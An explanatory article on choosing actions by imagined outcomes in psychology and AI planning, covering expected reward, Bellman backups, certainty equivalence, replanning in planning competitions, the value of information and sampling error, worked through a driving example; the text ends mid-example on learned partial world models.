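# Choosing actions by imagining possible futures: expected-reward evaluation in people and in planning machines

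## Choosing by imagined outcomes: the basic terms

An agent chooses by imagined outcomes when it predicts what might follow from each available action, scores each predicted outcome, and takes the action with the best average score, weighted by likelihood. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. Psychologists usually call this planning or deliberation. In artificial intelligence, researchers study it mostly in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible. The two fields share a vocabulary, largely because psychologists who study planning have borrowed it from computer science.

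The idea predates both fields in their present form. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the British psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model before it acts. His main example was an engineer designing a bridge. The engineer describes the bridge in words and numbers, reasons from these to further words and numbers, and then builds the design this reasoning supports. This avoids having to build one bridge after another and send a train over each to see which stands. A model need not look like what it represents. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers, and it worked because it combined oscillations the way a tide does. Craik added that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, which remains the standard worry about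 planning with a model.

Five years later the American psychologist Edward Tolman published "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", which argued that rats learn the layout of a maze even without a reward. Part of the evidence came from a 1929 experiment by Blodgett, whose rats explored a maze with no food in it and seemed to learn little. Once food appeared in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start. Many later writers read Tolman's maps as an early theory of inner representation, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading projects later psychology onto the article and badly distorts it. If Delmore is right, current theories of planning are less directly connected to Tolman's work than they appear.

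Since 2007 psychologists have used "prospection" as a general word for the representation of possible futures. In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) used it to answer the old objection that goals cannot explain actions because the future cannot act on the present. Their answer is that the agent chooses using a representation it has now, in the simplest case a conditional of the form "if X, then Y", along with an evaluation of Y.

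### A drive to work

Craik wrote that the organism concludes which alternative is best, but he gave no rule for reaching that conclusion. The usual rule is easiest to see in a small example.

A driver wants to get to work in as little time as possible. The back road always takes 32 minutes. Driving up the motorway to a certain exit takes 10 minutes. On seven mornings in ten, the motorway is clear beyond that exit and the rest of the trip takes 15 minutes. On the other three, there is a jam, and the driver can either leave at the exit and take side streets for another 30 minutes or stay on the motorway. Half of the jams clear, and the rest of the trip then takes 20 minutes. Otherwise, it takes 60.

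The *state* is the driver's situation at one moment, described fully enough that nothing else about the past affects what comes next. Being at home is one state, and being at the exit with brake lights ahead is another. An *action* is something the driver can do in a state. A *reward* is a number for how good an immediate outcome is, and here each minute on the road has a reward of −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events, so a 25-minute drive has a return of −25.

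Over longer stretches, later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies each reward by a number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward on the tenth step counts for about 39% of its full value. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when rewards continue forever. For a half-hour drive, γ can be 1, so the rewards are simply added.

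A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. "Take the motorway, and leave at the exit if there is a jam" is a complete policy for this problem. A *value function* is a stored estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from an action in that state. Value differs from reward because it includes all the rewards still to come. One minute in the jam gives a reward of −1, but being at the exit with a jam ahead has a value of −30 if the driver's policy is to leave.

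The driver's *world model* is whatever the driver uses to predict the next state and reward from the current state and an action. Here, it is knowledge of how long each stretch takes and how often jams form. Some models list every possible next state with its probability. Others produce only one possible next state at a time, which is often much easier, just as throwing a dozen dice and reading off the total is easier than working out the odds of every total. Running a model forward step by step gives a *rollout*, one imagined course of events. For example, the driver might imagine taking the motorway, meeting a jam, staying put until it clears, and arriving after 30 minutes.

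### Expected reward

A single rollout can be badly unrepresentative. The *expected reward* of an action is the average return over its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

expected reward = Σᵢ pᵢ × Gᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, given the action, and Gᵢ is the return that comes with it. ("Expected return" would be the stricter name, since the sum covers everything that follows and not just the next reward.)

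Suppose the driver takes the motorway and plans to wait out any jam. The trip then takes 25 minutes with probability 0.7, 30 minutes with probability 0.15 and 70 minutes with probability 0.15. The expected reward is (0.7 × −25) + (0.15 × −30) + (0.15 × −70) = −32.5. Over many mornings the driver's trips would average 32.5 minutes, although no single trip takes that long. An agent that cannot calculate the expected reward exactly can approximate it by averaging the rewards from many rollouts.

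The sum treats a 70-minute drive as exactly twice as bad as a 35-minute one, but it is more than twice as bad for a driver who would lose their job by arriving that late. *Utility* is the subjective worth of an outcome, and it need not rise or fall in proportion to minutes, money or points. To account for this, the agent replaces the raw scores with utilities and averages as before.

### Working back from the end

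On these figures the back road scores slightly higher, at −32 against −32.5. But the calculation so far ignores that the driver can wait until there is a jam before deciding what to do about it.

A *decision tree* is a diagram of the actions available at each point and the states they could lead to. It branches at choices, where the agent picks an action, and at *chance nodes*, where the world determines which branch follows. To evaluate the tree, the agent starts at the far ends and works back to the root. It takes the probability-weighted average of the branches' values at each chance node and the highest value at each choice. This procedure is called "backing up" because the agent carries each result back to the preceding point.

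| Point in the tree | Type | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the jam | chance | half of −20 plus half of −60 | −40 |
| At the exit, jam ahead | choice | better of −40 (stay) and −30 (leave) | −30 |
| On reaching the exit | chance | 0.7 × −15 plus 0.3 × −30 | −19.5 |
| At home | choice | better of −10 − 19.5 (motorway) and −32 (back road) | −29.5 |

The exit makes the motorway the better choice after all, even though the driver will use it on only three mornings in ten. The two operations are not interchangeable, because taking the maximum at a chance node would wrongly assume that the driver can choose a clear road.

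The same procedure in symbols is the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s. The sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s, and r is the reward on the way there. The value of a state is the value of the best action in it, and the value of an action is the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Although V appears on both sides, the equation can be solved here because a finished drive has a value of 0 and the calculation can start from there. This form of the equation assumes that the agent will also choose well at every later point. For an agent with a fixed policy, an average over the actions that policy would take replaces the maximum.

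### Why no planner looks at everything

The driver's tree has five endings, but most trees are much larger. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out in a 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, that an agent with K options at each of N steps faces K to the power N sequences. Over ten steps, three options per step give 59,049 sequences, and ten options give ten billion. Chance increases the number of paths further. If every action can lead to b different states, there are (K × b) to the power N paths. With two options per step over ten steps, there are 1,024 paths when outcomes are certain and about a million when each action has two possible outcomes.

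Many paths lead to the same state, so a planner that stores one value per state can avoid repeating calculations. But the number of states also soon becomes too large. Kuperwajs and colleagues give the example of 4-in-a-row, a variant of tic-tac-toe in which two players try to line up four tokens on a 4-by-9 board. The rules are simple, but the game has roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play is still going. A program that evaluated a million of them every second would need about 380 years.

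Every real planner therefore leaves things out. It can cut depth by stopping after a few steps and using a stored value in place of the rest of the tree. The driver does this by treating "jam at the exit" as worth −30, and the quality of the plan then depends on how accurate that number is. A planner can also cut breadth by dropping branches that look poor, or by sampling a few outcomes instead of listing them all. It may then miss a branch that begins badly and ends well, or a rare disaster that isn't in the sample. Finally, it can cut detail, planning with "take the motorway" instead of each lane change.

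Researchers also study how to divide a limited amount of thinking between depth and breadth. According to work reviewed by Kuperwajs and colleagues, the best policy in large trees is to sample few branches at each level in order to reach the deep levels. Searching more broadly is only slightly better when good outcomes are scarce or the planner can take very few samples.

### Stored values and fresh predictions

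*Model-based* choice means choosing by predicting consequences. If a model-based driver hears on the radio that the exit is closed, they can recalculate the tree before leaving home, find that the motorway is now worth −32.5, and take the back road instead.

*Model-free* choice means choosing by stored values learned from past reward. A model-free driver has a stored value of about −29.5 for the motorway but no record of where it came from, so the news about the exit doesn't change it. The driver keeps taking the motorway until enough bad mornings have lowered the value. But choosing this way takes almost no effort.

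An agent can use its world model at different times. In *decision-time planning*, it evaluates actions just before taking one, as the driver does at the front door, and can discard the calculation once the action is under way.

In *background planning*, the agent uses the model between decisions to improve a policy or value function, which it later uses to act without search. The driver hears the night before that the exit is closed, thinks through the routes, and takes the back road the next morning without further thought. To an observer, this would look exactly like habit, although the driver has already allowed for the closed exit.

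### Three disputes

Researchers disagree about how many futures an agent needs to consider. Weighing many futures takes a lot of computation. A deterministic optimiser predicts one future for each plan and picks the plan whose predicted future scores best. It may do about as well as an agent that weighs many futures if it can predict again whenever events differ from its prediction.

They also disagree about whether people simulate outcomes when they face a choice or mostly rely on values worked out beforehand. This is hard to settle because both accounts can predict the same behaviour, as with the driver in the bath. Researchers can't observe planning directly, either. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that the main method is to fit a computational model to people's choices and check how closely it predicts them. There are also intermediate possibilities, such as the successor representation,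 a stored table of how often to expect each state after each other state. An agent can combine this table with the current rewards to get values without stepping through the future.

The dispute about machines concerns systems that learn their own world model. Some search through imagined futures before each action, for example with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates its rollouts on branches that have gone well so far. Others use the model only for practice, then act directly from a trained policy, much as a person acts by reflex. Search takes time at every decision, and an error in the model can immediately lead to a bad choice. A trained policy produces an action at once, but it may be of no use in situations that the practice didn't cover.

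## The case for planning on one best-guess future

A deterministic optimiser judges each plan by a single predicted future. To put this exactly, let w stand for everything the agent doesn't control, such as traffic, and let G(a, w) be the return from plan a if events turn out as w. The optimiser settles on a single guess, ŵ, and chooses the plan with the highest

G(a, ŵ)

An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the plan with the highest

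Σ p(w) × G(a, w)

The best guess is usually either the most likely future or the average one, and the two can lead to different plans. On the drive to work, the motorway most likely takes 25 minutes, which is faster than the back road's 32. But the motorway averages 32.5 minutes for a driver who waits out every jam, so planning on the average favours the back road.

People who defend planning on one future accept that the future is uncertain. They argue that weighing many futures often leads to the same action but takes far more computation, because extra outcomes multiply the number of paths to check.

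### Deterministic procedures and deterministic predictions

The word "deterministic" can describe how an agent computes or what it predicts. A procedure is deterministic if it always makes the same choice from the same input. An agent that averages over many futures can therefore use a deterministic procedure, provided it calculates the average exactly. Working back through the driver's tree, for example, gives the same answer every morning. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture on planning in economics, writes the behaviour of an expected-value maximiser as a fixed function from the current situation to an action. A program that predicts one future per plan and breaks ties by tossing a coin is a deterministic optimiser in the sense used here, even though its procedure is not deterministic.

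The two kinds of agent differ in whether probabilities affect the choice. Suppose the chance of a jam rises from 30% to 49%. A clear road is still more likely than a jam, so an optimiser that plans on the most likely outcome still takes the motorway. An agent that weighs both cases now expects the motorway to take 32.35 minutes, even if it can leave at the exit when there is a jam, so it switches to the back road.

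### Certainty equivalence

The best mathematical argument for planning on one future came out of factory management. In the early 1950s the US Air Force and Navy paid a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, including Herbert Simon, to find rules for setting production, workforce and stock levels when demand was uncertain. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, a middle manager had to be able to work out the rule in a few hours on a desk calculator, and someone without mathematical training had to be able to update it in five minutes once a month. Nobody could weigh thousands of possible futures under those conditions. In 1956 Simon proved that, for one class of problems, the manager needs only the expected value of future demand and can ignore the rest of the probability distribution.

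A one-step version shows why. A warehouse has x units more stock than it wants. The manager changes the stock by u, and then demand changes it by a further w, which has a mean of zero and a variance of s. The next state is therefore x + u + w. The cost is the square of the next state plus r times u squared, where r says how expensive it is to make changes. The expected cost is

E[(x + u + w)²] + ru²

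= (x + u)² + 2(x + u)E[w] + E[w²] + ru²

= (x + u)² + s + ru²

The middle term disappears because w has a mean of zero, and E[w²] is just the variance. To find the minimum, set the slope with respect to u to zero:

2(x + u) + 2ru = 0, so u = −x/(1 + r)

The answer does not depend on the variance s, so a manager who pretends that w will be exactly zero gets the same one. Planning on the average future therefore loses nothing.

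Planning on one best guess does, however, underestimate the expected cost. If the warehouse is 10 units over and r is 1, the best change is −5 whatever the noise. The deterministic optimiser predicts a cost of 50, but the true expected cost is 50 + s, where s is the variance of the noise. With a variance of 100, that is 150. QuantEcon checked the same pattern numerically in a problem with many steps. Across 80 noise levels, the decision rule stayed the same while the expected cost rose with the noise. So the optimiser's prediction is no use for deciding whether to run the warehouse or how much to pay for steadier demand.

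The result extends to many steps. With the best final action, the expected cost is rx²/(1 + r) + s, which is again a multiple of x squared plus a constant that no action can change, so the same argument works for each earlier step. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, stated the result for the first action only. Later actions should depend on shocks that haven't happened yet, so the agent has to look at the new state and plan again at each step.

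*Quadratic Criterion / Linear Dynamics*, a set of course notes, lists strict conditions for the general case: the next state must be a linear function of the current state and the action, plus independent random shocks, and the cost at each step must be a convex quadratic. A squared cost treats ten units too many as just as bad as ten too few, which is wrong for a hospital's blood supply. The action also mustn't affect the size of the shocks. If bigger changes to the stock produce bigger errors, so that the next state is x + u + uw, the best action becomes −x/(1 + r + s), and noise is a reason to make smaller changes. There can't be hard limits either, because the linear rule will sometimes give a negative number of goods for a factory to produce.

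Outside these conditions, the loss may still be bounded. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) consider a one-step problem in which the penalty is the distance from the target rather than its square. Planning on the mean then gives a penalty at most three times the optimum, though some examples come arbitrarily close to that limit. This guarantee is weak, but it requires knowing only the mean of the distribution.

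### Replanning

Theil's agent plans again at every step, which is useful well beyond linear problems. A driver might set out on the motorway because a clear road is the most likely outcome. On three mornings in ten, the driver sees brake lights at the exit and predicts again. Waiting takes 40 minutes on average and the side streets take 30, so the driver leaves the motorway. This driver didn't consider jams before leaving home, but takes the same route each day as a driver who worked through the whole decision tree in advance, and both average 29.5 minutes.

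Engineers do this in model predictive control, which has run oil refineries and chemical plants since the 1970s. The controller measures the current state, such as temperatures and pressures, and uses a model to predict what would happen over the next hour, say, under each candidate series of valve settings. It finds the series with the best predicted result that respects the plant's limits. Then it applies only the first setting, measures again a minute later and repeats the whole calculation with the hour moved forward. In the basic version there is one predicted future per series. The predictions are always somewhat wrong, but an error has only a minute to build up before the next measurement corrects it. (MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model, also predicts a single next state for each action.)

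Surprising evidence for replanning came from the 2004 International Planning Competition, the first with a track for problems in which actions have uncertain results. Most entrants built planners that took the probabilities into account. The overall winner, FF-Replan, instead replaced each uncertain action with one that always had its most likely outcome, and gave the resulting problem to FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems (Yoon, Fern and Givan, *FF-Replan*, 2007). It followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened, then called FF again from the new state.

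Fourteen of the 20 problems were versions of Blocksworld, where the planner stacks blocks that slip a quarter of the time, or Boxworld, where it delivers boxes with trucks that end up in the wrong city one time in five. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials on 12 of those 14 problems. Its advantage was speed, because FF searches only the states that seem to lie on the way to the goal, while many probabilistic planners try to compute values or policies for every state.

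Yoon and colleagues later built a second version that turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action the planner can pick, so it plans as if every action will turn out in whichever way suits the plan. On the 2006 competition's problems, it reached the goal in about 77% of trials, averaged over nine kinds of problem. The official winner, FPG, completed 2,199 of 4,050 rounds, or 54%, according to *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006).

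These results are usually described as a victory for planning on one future, and they are, but the version that won in 2006 planned on an optimistic future rather than the best-guess one. On the same problems, the original version, which used the most likely outcomes, averaged only about 41%, less than FPG, and failed every trial in three of the nine kinds of problem. Zeno Travel, one of the 2004 problems, shows how this can happen. Getting passengers aboard a plane succeeds on only one attempt in 20, so the most likely result of any attempt is that nothing happens. A planner that keeps only that result has no way to get anyone aboard, and the original version failed all 30 trials. The optimistic version succeeded in all 30 because it repeated the attempt until it worked.

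Replanning also has drawbacks. On the 2006 Blocksworld problems, the optimistic version took about twice as many actions per success as FOALP, a probabilistic planner that solved every problem. Jiménez, Coles and Smith point out that plans that ignore probabilities can be fragile, so the agent has to replan too often. Hiatt and Simmons (2007) warn in *Towards probabilistic plan management* that replanning during execution can require a prohibitive amount of computation in large problems.

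### Problems that defeat replanning

Replanning only helps an agent that is still in a position to reach its goal. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, used this to work out which problems really require a planner to consider probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions informally:

- There is more than one path to the goal.
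- The agent's choices affect which path it takes, so the difference isn't just luck.
- There is a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach, and the agent can make it less likely without giving up on the goal. At some point on the way, two actions both leave a chance of success, but one carries a higher risk of the dead end.

Their smallest example, which Thiébaux and Little also wrote up as a test problem, has someone stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder put back, while climbing down without it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it because it takes one step and calling for help takes two. The optimistic planner makes the same choice, and neither can replan after a fatal fall.

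A partial repair still uses a deterministic planner. Each outcome becomes a separate action, as before, but with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding these penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go exactly as predicted. The unaided climb now has a penalty of about 0.51 and calling for help has none, so the planner calls for help. But this method measures the probability of only one course of events, so it may understate the safety of a plan that can succeed in several ways. The repaired planner also still chooses badly on many other problems.

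The 2004 organisers had deliberately included a few problems of this kind. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) gives the best achievable results. In Tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre on 15% of moves and is stranded if it has no spare. The shortest route has nine moves and no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23%. A longer route past the spare tyres succeeds 57% of the time, but a planner that predicts a trip without flats has no reason to collect a spare. In Towers of Hanoise, a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a dropped disk is lost forever, and the safest way to move disks changes partway through. In Exploding Blocksworld, putting down a block may blow up whatever is underneath, including the table.

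| Problem | Best possible | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, any outcome | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld (no roadside rescue) | 57% | 23% | 23% | 53% |
| Towers of Hanoise | 62% | 0% | 37% | 57% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 49% | 10% | 17% | 0% |

The last three columns are success rates over 30 trials, and the Tireworld row leaves out an entrant that benefited from a bug in the competition server. Thirty trials is not many, but FF-Replan's 23% in Tireworld matches the calculation for the shortest route, and planners that used the probabilities came close to the optimum on two of the three problems. Exploding Blocksworld is harder to interpret. Taking account of the danger helps only if the planner can finish the calculation, and although FF-Replan did badly, no other entrant succeeded even once and several didn't attempt the problem.

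FF-Replan won in 2004 largely because of the choice of problems, as Younes and colleagues acknowledge. In most of the problems, they write, a failed action only wasted time, and adding that sort of noise to a classical puzzle doesn't make it a real test of planning under uncertainty. In 2006, five of the nine kinds of problem had dead ends, and the optimistic FF-Replan still came first on three of those five. Yoon and colleagues attributed this mainly to its speed, but they also found that the new Exploding Blocksworld problems were much easier than the old one, and that many Tireworld problems needed no careful choice of route. They suggested that future organisers run a replanner on their problems in advance to make sure it does badly.

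They also proposed ways to make FF-Replan consider more than one future. In hindsight optimisation, the program draws random numbers that fix in advance how every action will turn out, finds a plan for that future and records its first action. It repeats this for many random futures and takes the action that comes up most often. In policy rollout, it simulates each available action many times, lets FF-Replan choose the actions that follow, and compares the average results. A prototype of policy rollout did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 Exploding Blocksworld problems. RFF, a similar planner by Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, won the 2008 International Planning Competition's track for probabilistic problems in which the planner can always see the current state. RFF still gets its plans from a deterministic planner, but it simulates many runs to estimate how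 often they would fail.

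## The case for weighing many possible futures

Replanning helped the driver on the motorway because there was an exit just before the jam. Now suppose the driver has to choose between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 an accident makes the trip take 90. The driver can't turn round on the bridge. The ring road always takes 30 minutes.

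A deterministic optimiser that plans on the likeliest future compares 20 minutes with 30 and takes the bridge. Its trips then average

(0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 90) = 34 minutes

An agent that weighs both futures makes this calculation before leaving home and takes the ring road. Predicting again when the brake lights appear doesn't help the optimiser, because it is already on the bridge.

The *value of allowing for uncertainty* is how much better an agent does on average by using the probabilities than by planning on one reference future. Here it is 34 − 30 = 4 minutes, but it depends on the reference chosen. *The value of the stochastic solution* (Birge, 1982) compares the full calculation with one that replaces the uncertain quantities with their expected values. By that measure the driver gains nothing, because a driver who plans on average times also compares 34 with 30 and takes the ring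 road.

The gain can also be small. gamma-opt's *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, a set of course notes, describes a farmer who must divide land between crops before knowing whether yields will be average, 20% lower or 20% higher. Planning for an average year earns $107,240 on average, and weighing all three cases earns $108,390, about 1% more. A farmer might reasonably skip the extra calculation in a problem like this. Birge developed a way to bound the gain by solving smaller problems, so a planner can estimate roughly how large it is before doing the full calculation.

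### Deadlines

Average times are a good guide only if every extra minute is equally bad. Suppose the driver has to catch a train that leaves in 25 minutes, and nothing else matters. The ring road still has the better average, but a driver who takes it always misses the train, while one who takes the bridge catches it on four days out of five.

If the train leaves in 35 minutes, the ring road is certain to be fast enough. The bridge takes 34 minutes on average, so an agent that plans using average times treats both routes as safe. If the ring road charges a small toll, this agent takes the bridge to save money and misses one train in five. An agent that plans using only the most likely future makes the same mistake.

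The remedy is to average utilities instead of times. If U(t) is the utility of arriving after t minutes, the average of U(t) is generally different from U of the average t. The two are guaranteed to match only when U is a straight line. (With the squared cost of certainty equivalence they differ, but the best action stays the same.)

### Paying to find out

Now drop the train, and let the driver check a traffic report before leaving, which takes 2 minutes. The plan "check, then take the bridge if it is clear and the ring road if it isn't" has an average time of

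0.8 × (2 + 20) + 0.2 × (2 + 30) = 24 minutes

Checking the bridge before choosing a route beats taking the ring road by 6 minutes on average, but a deterministic optimiser will never check, because it plans for a single predicted future. If it predicts a clear bridge, checking lengthens the trip from 20 minutes to 22, and if it predicts an accident, from 30 to 32. Checking helps only because the best route differs between futures, which an agent can't see unless it considers more than one of them at once.

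A driver who knew the state of the bridge without spending time to check would average (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 30) = 22 minutes. The *value of perfect information* is the average time this saves over the best uninformed plan, 30 − 22 = 8 minutes. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (Avriel and Williams, 1970) describes it as an upper limit on what any survey or investigation is worth. So the driver should refuse a check that takes 9 minutes, however accurate it is.

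| What the driver does | Average time |
|---|---|
| Plans on the likeliest future and takes the bridge | 34 |
| Weighs both futures and takes the ring road | 30 |
| Checks for 2 minutes, then chooses | 24 |
| Knows the state of the bridge for free | 22 |

Real traffic reports are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is an accident. When it reports a clear bridge, the chance of an accident falls from 20% to about 6%, and the driver takes the bridge. When it reports an accident, the chance is only 50%, but that is enough to make the ring road better. The drive then averages 26 minutes, so the report saves 4 minutes instead of 8, or 2 after subtracting the time spent checking it.

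Information can be worthless, though. If the train leaves in 25 minutes, the ring road is too slow, so the driver should take the bridge regardless of the report. Leaving aside the resources spent getting it, information can't have a negative expected value for an agent that uses it correctly. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves this by pointing out that the agent can always ignore the information and do what it would have done without it.

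An agent that can keep observing also needs to know when to stop. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies an agent that can delay collecting a reward to make more observations. Under the paper's assumptions, the benefit of further observations eventually becomes smaller than the loss from waiting for them. In one of its examples, the agent can ignore everything after the eighth observation without losing anything.

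### Planning with knowledge one won't have

The figure of 22 minutes is dangerous because it is so easy to compute. A program can take each future in turn, find the best plan for it with a fast deterministic planner, and average the results. In symbols, with G(a, w) as the return from plan a in future w, this is the left-hand side of

Σ p(w) × maxₐ G(a, w) ≥ maxₐ Σ p(w) × G(a, w)

The left-hand side allows a separate plan for each future, while the right-hand side requires one plan for all of them. For the driver, these equal −22 and −30. A driver without information about the bridge can't average 22 minutes, because that would mean taking the bridge on exactly the days when it is clear.

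Hindsight optimisation, which finds a plan for each of many randomly drawn futures, can make this error but is still useful. In *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) found that it beat FF-Replan on many problems, and also gave examples in which it goes wrong. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) applies it to drivers looking for a parking space, and notes that the predicted cost is always a lower bound because the calculation assumes that each driver knows which spaces will be free. This optimism does no harm if it doesn't change how the actions rank. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) calls the error "hindsight bias" and uses it to bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

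The ranking does change when the agent can spend time getting information. Suppose the driver's planner scores each first action as if the state of the bridge will be known from then on. It scores the bridge at 34 minutes, the ring road at 30 and the 2-minute check at 24. These scores look right, but the planner also scores sitting in the driveway for one minute at 1 + 22 = 23, the lowest of the four. So the driver sits there and learns nothing, and a minute later the planner produces the same four scores.

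Arora and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. Choosing the best door separately for each position of the tiger gives an average of 100, although an uninformed choice is worth 50 and listening first is worth 99. Their conclusion that planners of this kind will never listen is too strong. It holds for a planner that assumes it already knows where the tiger is, but one that assumes it will know after its first action scores listening at 99 and either door at 50, so it listens. It would give the same score to any other action that lost 1 point, even one that revealed nothing.

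Their other example is more convincing. A drone has to find a car hidden in a three-by-three grid. Moving to a neighbouring cell carries a penalty of 1, and climbing high enough to see the whole grid carries a penalty of 2. A planner that expects to know the car's position anyway has no reason to climb.

Card-playing programs have a similar problem, which researchers call *strategy fusion*. A common method deals the hidden cards at random many times, solves each deal as if all the cards were face up, and averages the results. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) gives an example in which a player can either leave with −0.6 or play rock-paper-scissors, which is worth 0 on average. When the program solves each case separately, it lets the opponent respond to a throw that the opponent can't actually see. It therefore underestimates the value of playing as −1 and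 chooses to leave.

*MAPLE* (2026) describes a remedy called Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search. It builds a single tree in which each node stands for all the situations a player can't tell apart, so the search has to evaluate each action across all of them. Likewise, the driver's plan may call for different actions in two futures only after the driver has observed a difference between them.

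### Sums, samples and their errors

An agent that averages sampled rollouts, instead of summing exactly at every chance node, makes an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. The bridge's travel time has a standard deviation of 28 minutes, so the average of n independent rollouts has a standard error of 28/√n minutes. That is 4 minutes with 49 rollouts and 2 minutes with 196, because halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The error doesn't depend on the number of possible futures, so a city with a billion possible traffic patterns needs no more rollouts than this bridge if its travel times are no more spread out.

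Small samples are risky when the bad outcome is rare. An agent that imagines five crossings has a 33% chance of imagining no accident, in which case it takes the bridge. With 100 crossings, it still picks the wrong route about 8% of the time. (People may also judge an option from only a few imagined outcomes.)

Matters get harder when the agent will make more choices later, because each rollout then needs a sensible way to continue. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, solved this with a tree of samples. From the current state, their algorithm tries each of the k available actions C times in a simulator, which returns a random next state each time. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps. Then it works back to the root. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*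 (2025) writes the calculation compactly, as follows:

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (1/C) × Σᵢ V̂(s′ᵢ)

V̂(s) = maxₐ Q̂(s, a)

Here s′₁ to s′_C are the sampled next states, and hats mark estimates. This is the Bellman equation with an average over C samples in place of the exact sum.

Kearns and colleagues proved that, for suitable values of C and H, the resulting choices come as close to optimal as the user likes. The running time is proportional to (kC)^H, and it doesn't depend on the number of states, which can even be infinite. A few samples may give a very poor picture of where an action can lead, but the algorithm needs only the average value of those places. If V_max is the largest possible value, the chance that one sampled average is off by more than λ is at most

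e^(−λ²C / V_max²)

For a fixed chance of failure, the error λ therefore shrinks as 1/√C, which is the square-root law again.

Meeting the guarantee as stated takes far too much computation. In a problem with two actions, a discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the value can be at most 10. To keep the loss within 1, the formulas in the proof require a tree 79 levels deep, with about 55 billion samples of each action at every node. Practical planners use much smaller trees and give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples at deeper levels, merging nodes that represent the same state, and using a stored value function instead of zero at the bottom of the tree. Researchers are still working on the amount of computation that deep trees require, for example in *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), which deals with continuous problems.

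Only part of the cost of weighing many futures comes from uncertainty, so the cost doesn't prove the case for planning on one future. Kearns and colleagues also showed that any planner that has only a simulator must sometimes call it a number of times that grows exponentially with depth. Their example is a tree of two-way choices with a reward hidden at one of its ends. It contains no chance events, so a deterministic optimiser would have to search it too. Uncertainty multiplies the number of calls by C at each level.

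Sampling can also make a planner undervalue information again. Suppose the driver's rollouts pick a route at random after the traffic check. Checking then averages 2 + (34 + 30)/2 = 34 minutes, which looks worse than the ring road. Rollouts reflect the check's true value only when they use its result to choose the route. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), planners that concentrate their rollouts on promising actions often give too few to information gathering, because it delays the reward. They would correct this if they had unlimited time, which is rarely the case.

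### A model that leaves out the bear

So far the agent has known the probabilities. An agent that learns its world model from experience can get them wrong, even with unlimited data. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem called AvoidFuzzyBear.

An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability, and can hug the bear or run away. Hugging the teddy gives 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best policy in the forest is to hug a teddy and run from a grizzly, which is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. The agent should stay at home, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

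Now suppose the agent learns a model that predicts the reward directly from its own actions, without representing the bear. Engineers have a good reason to build such models, since predicting everything a robot's camera will see is slow and difficult. Suppose also that the agent's past behaviour in the forest was sensible but imperfect. It hugged 90% of the teddies it met and 10% of the grizzlies. In its records, "visit the forest, then hug" mostly goes with teddies, so the model learns

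Σ p(bear | forest, hug) × reward(bear, hug) = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −0.5) = 0.85

The model has used the hug as evidence about the bear. That is correct for predicting what happened on a past visit, but a decision to hug made at home can't turn a grizzly into a teddy. For planning, the agent needs

Σ p(bear | forest) × reward(bear, hug) = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −0.5) = 0.25

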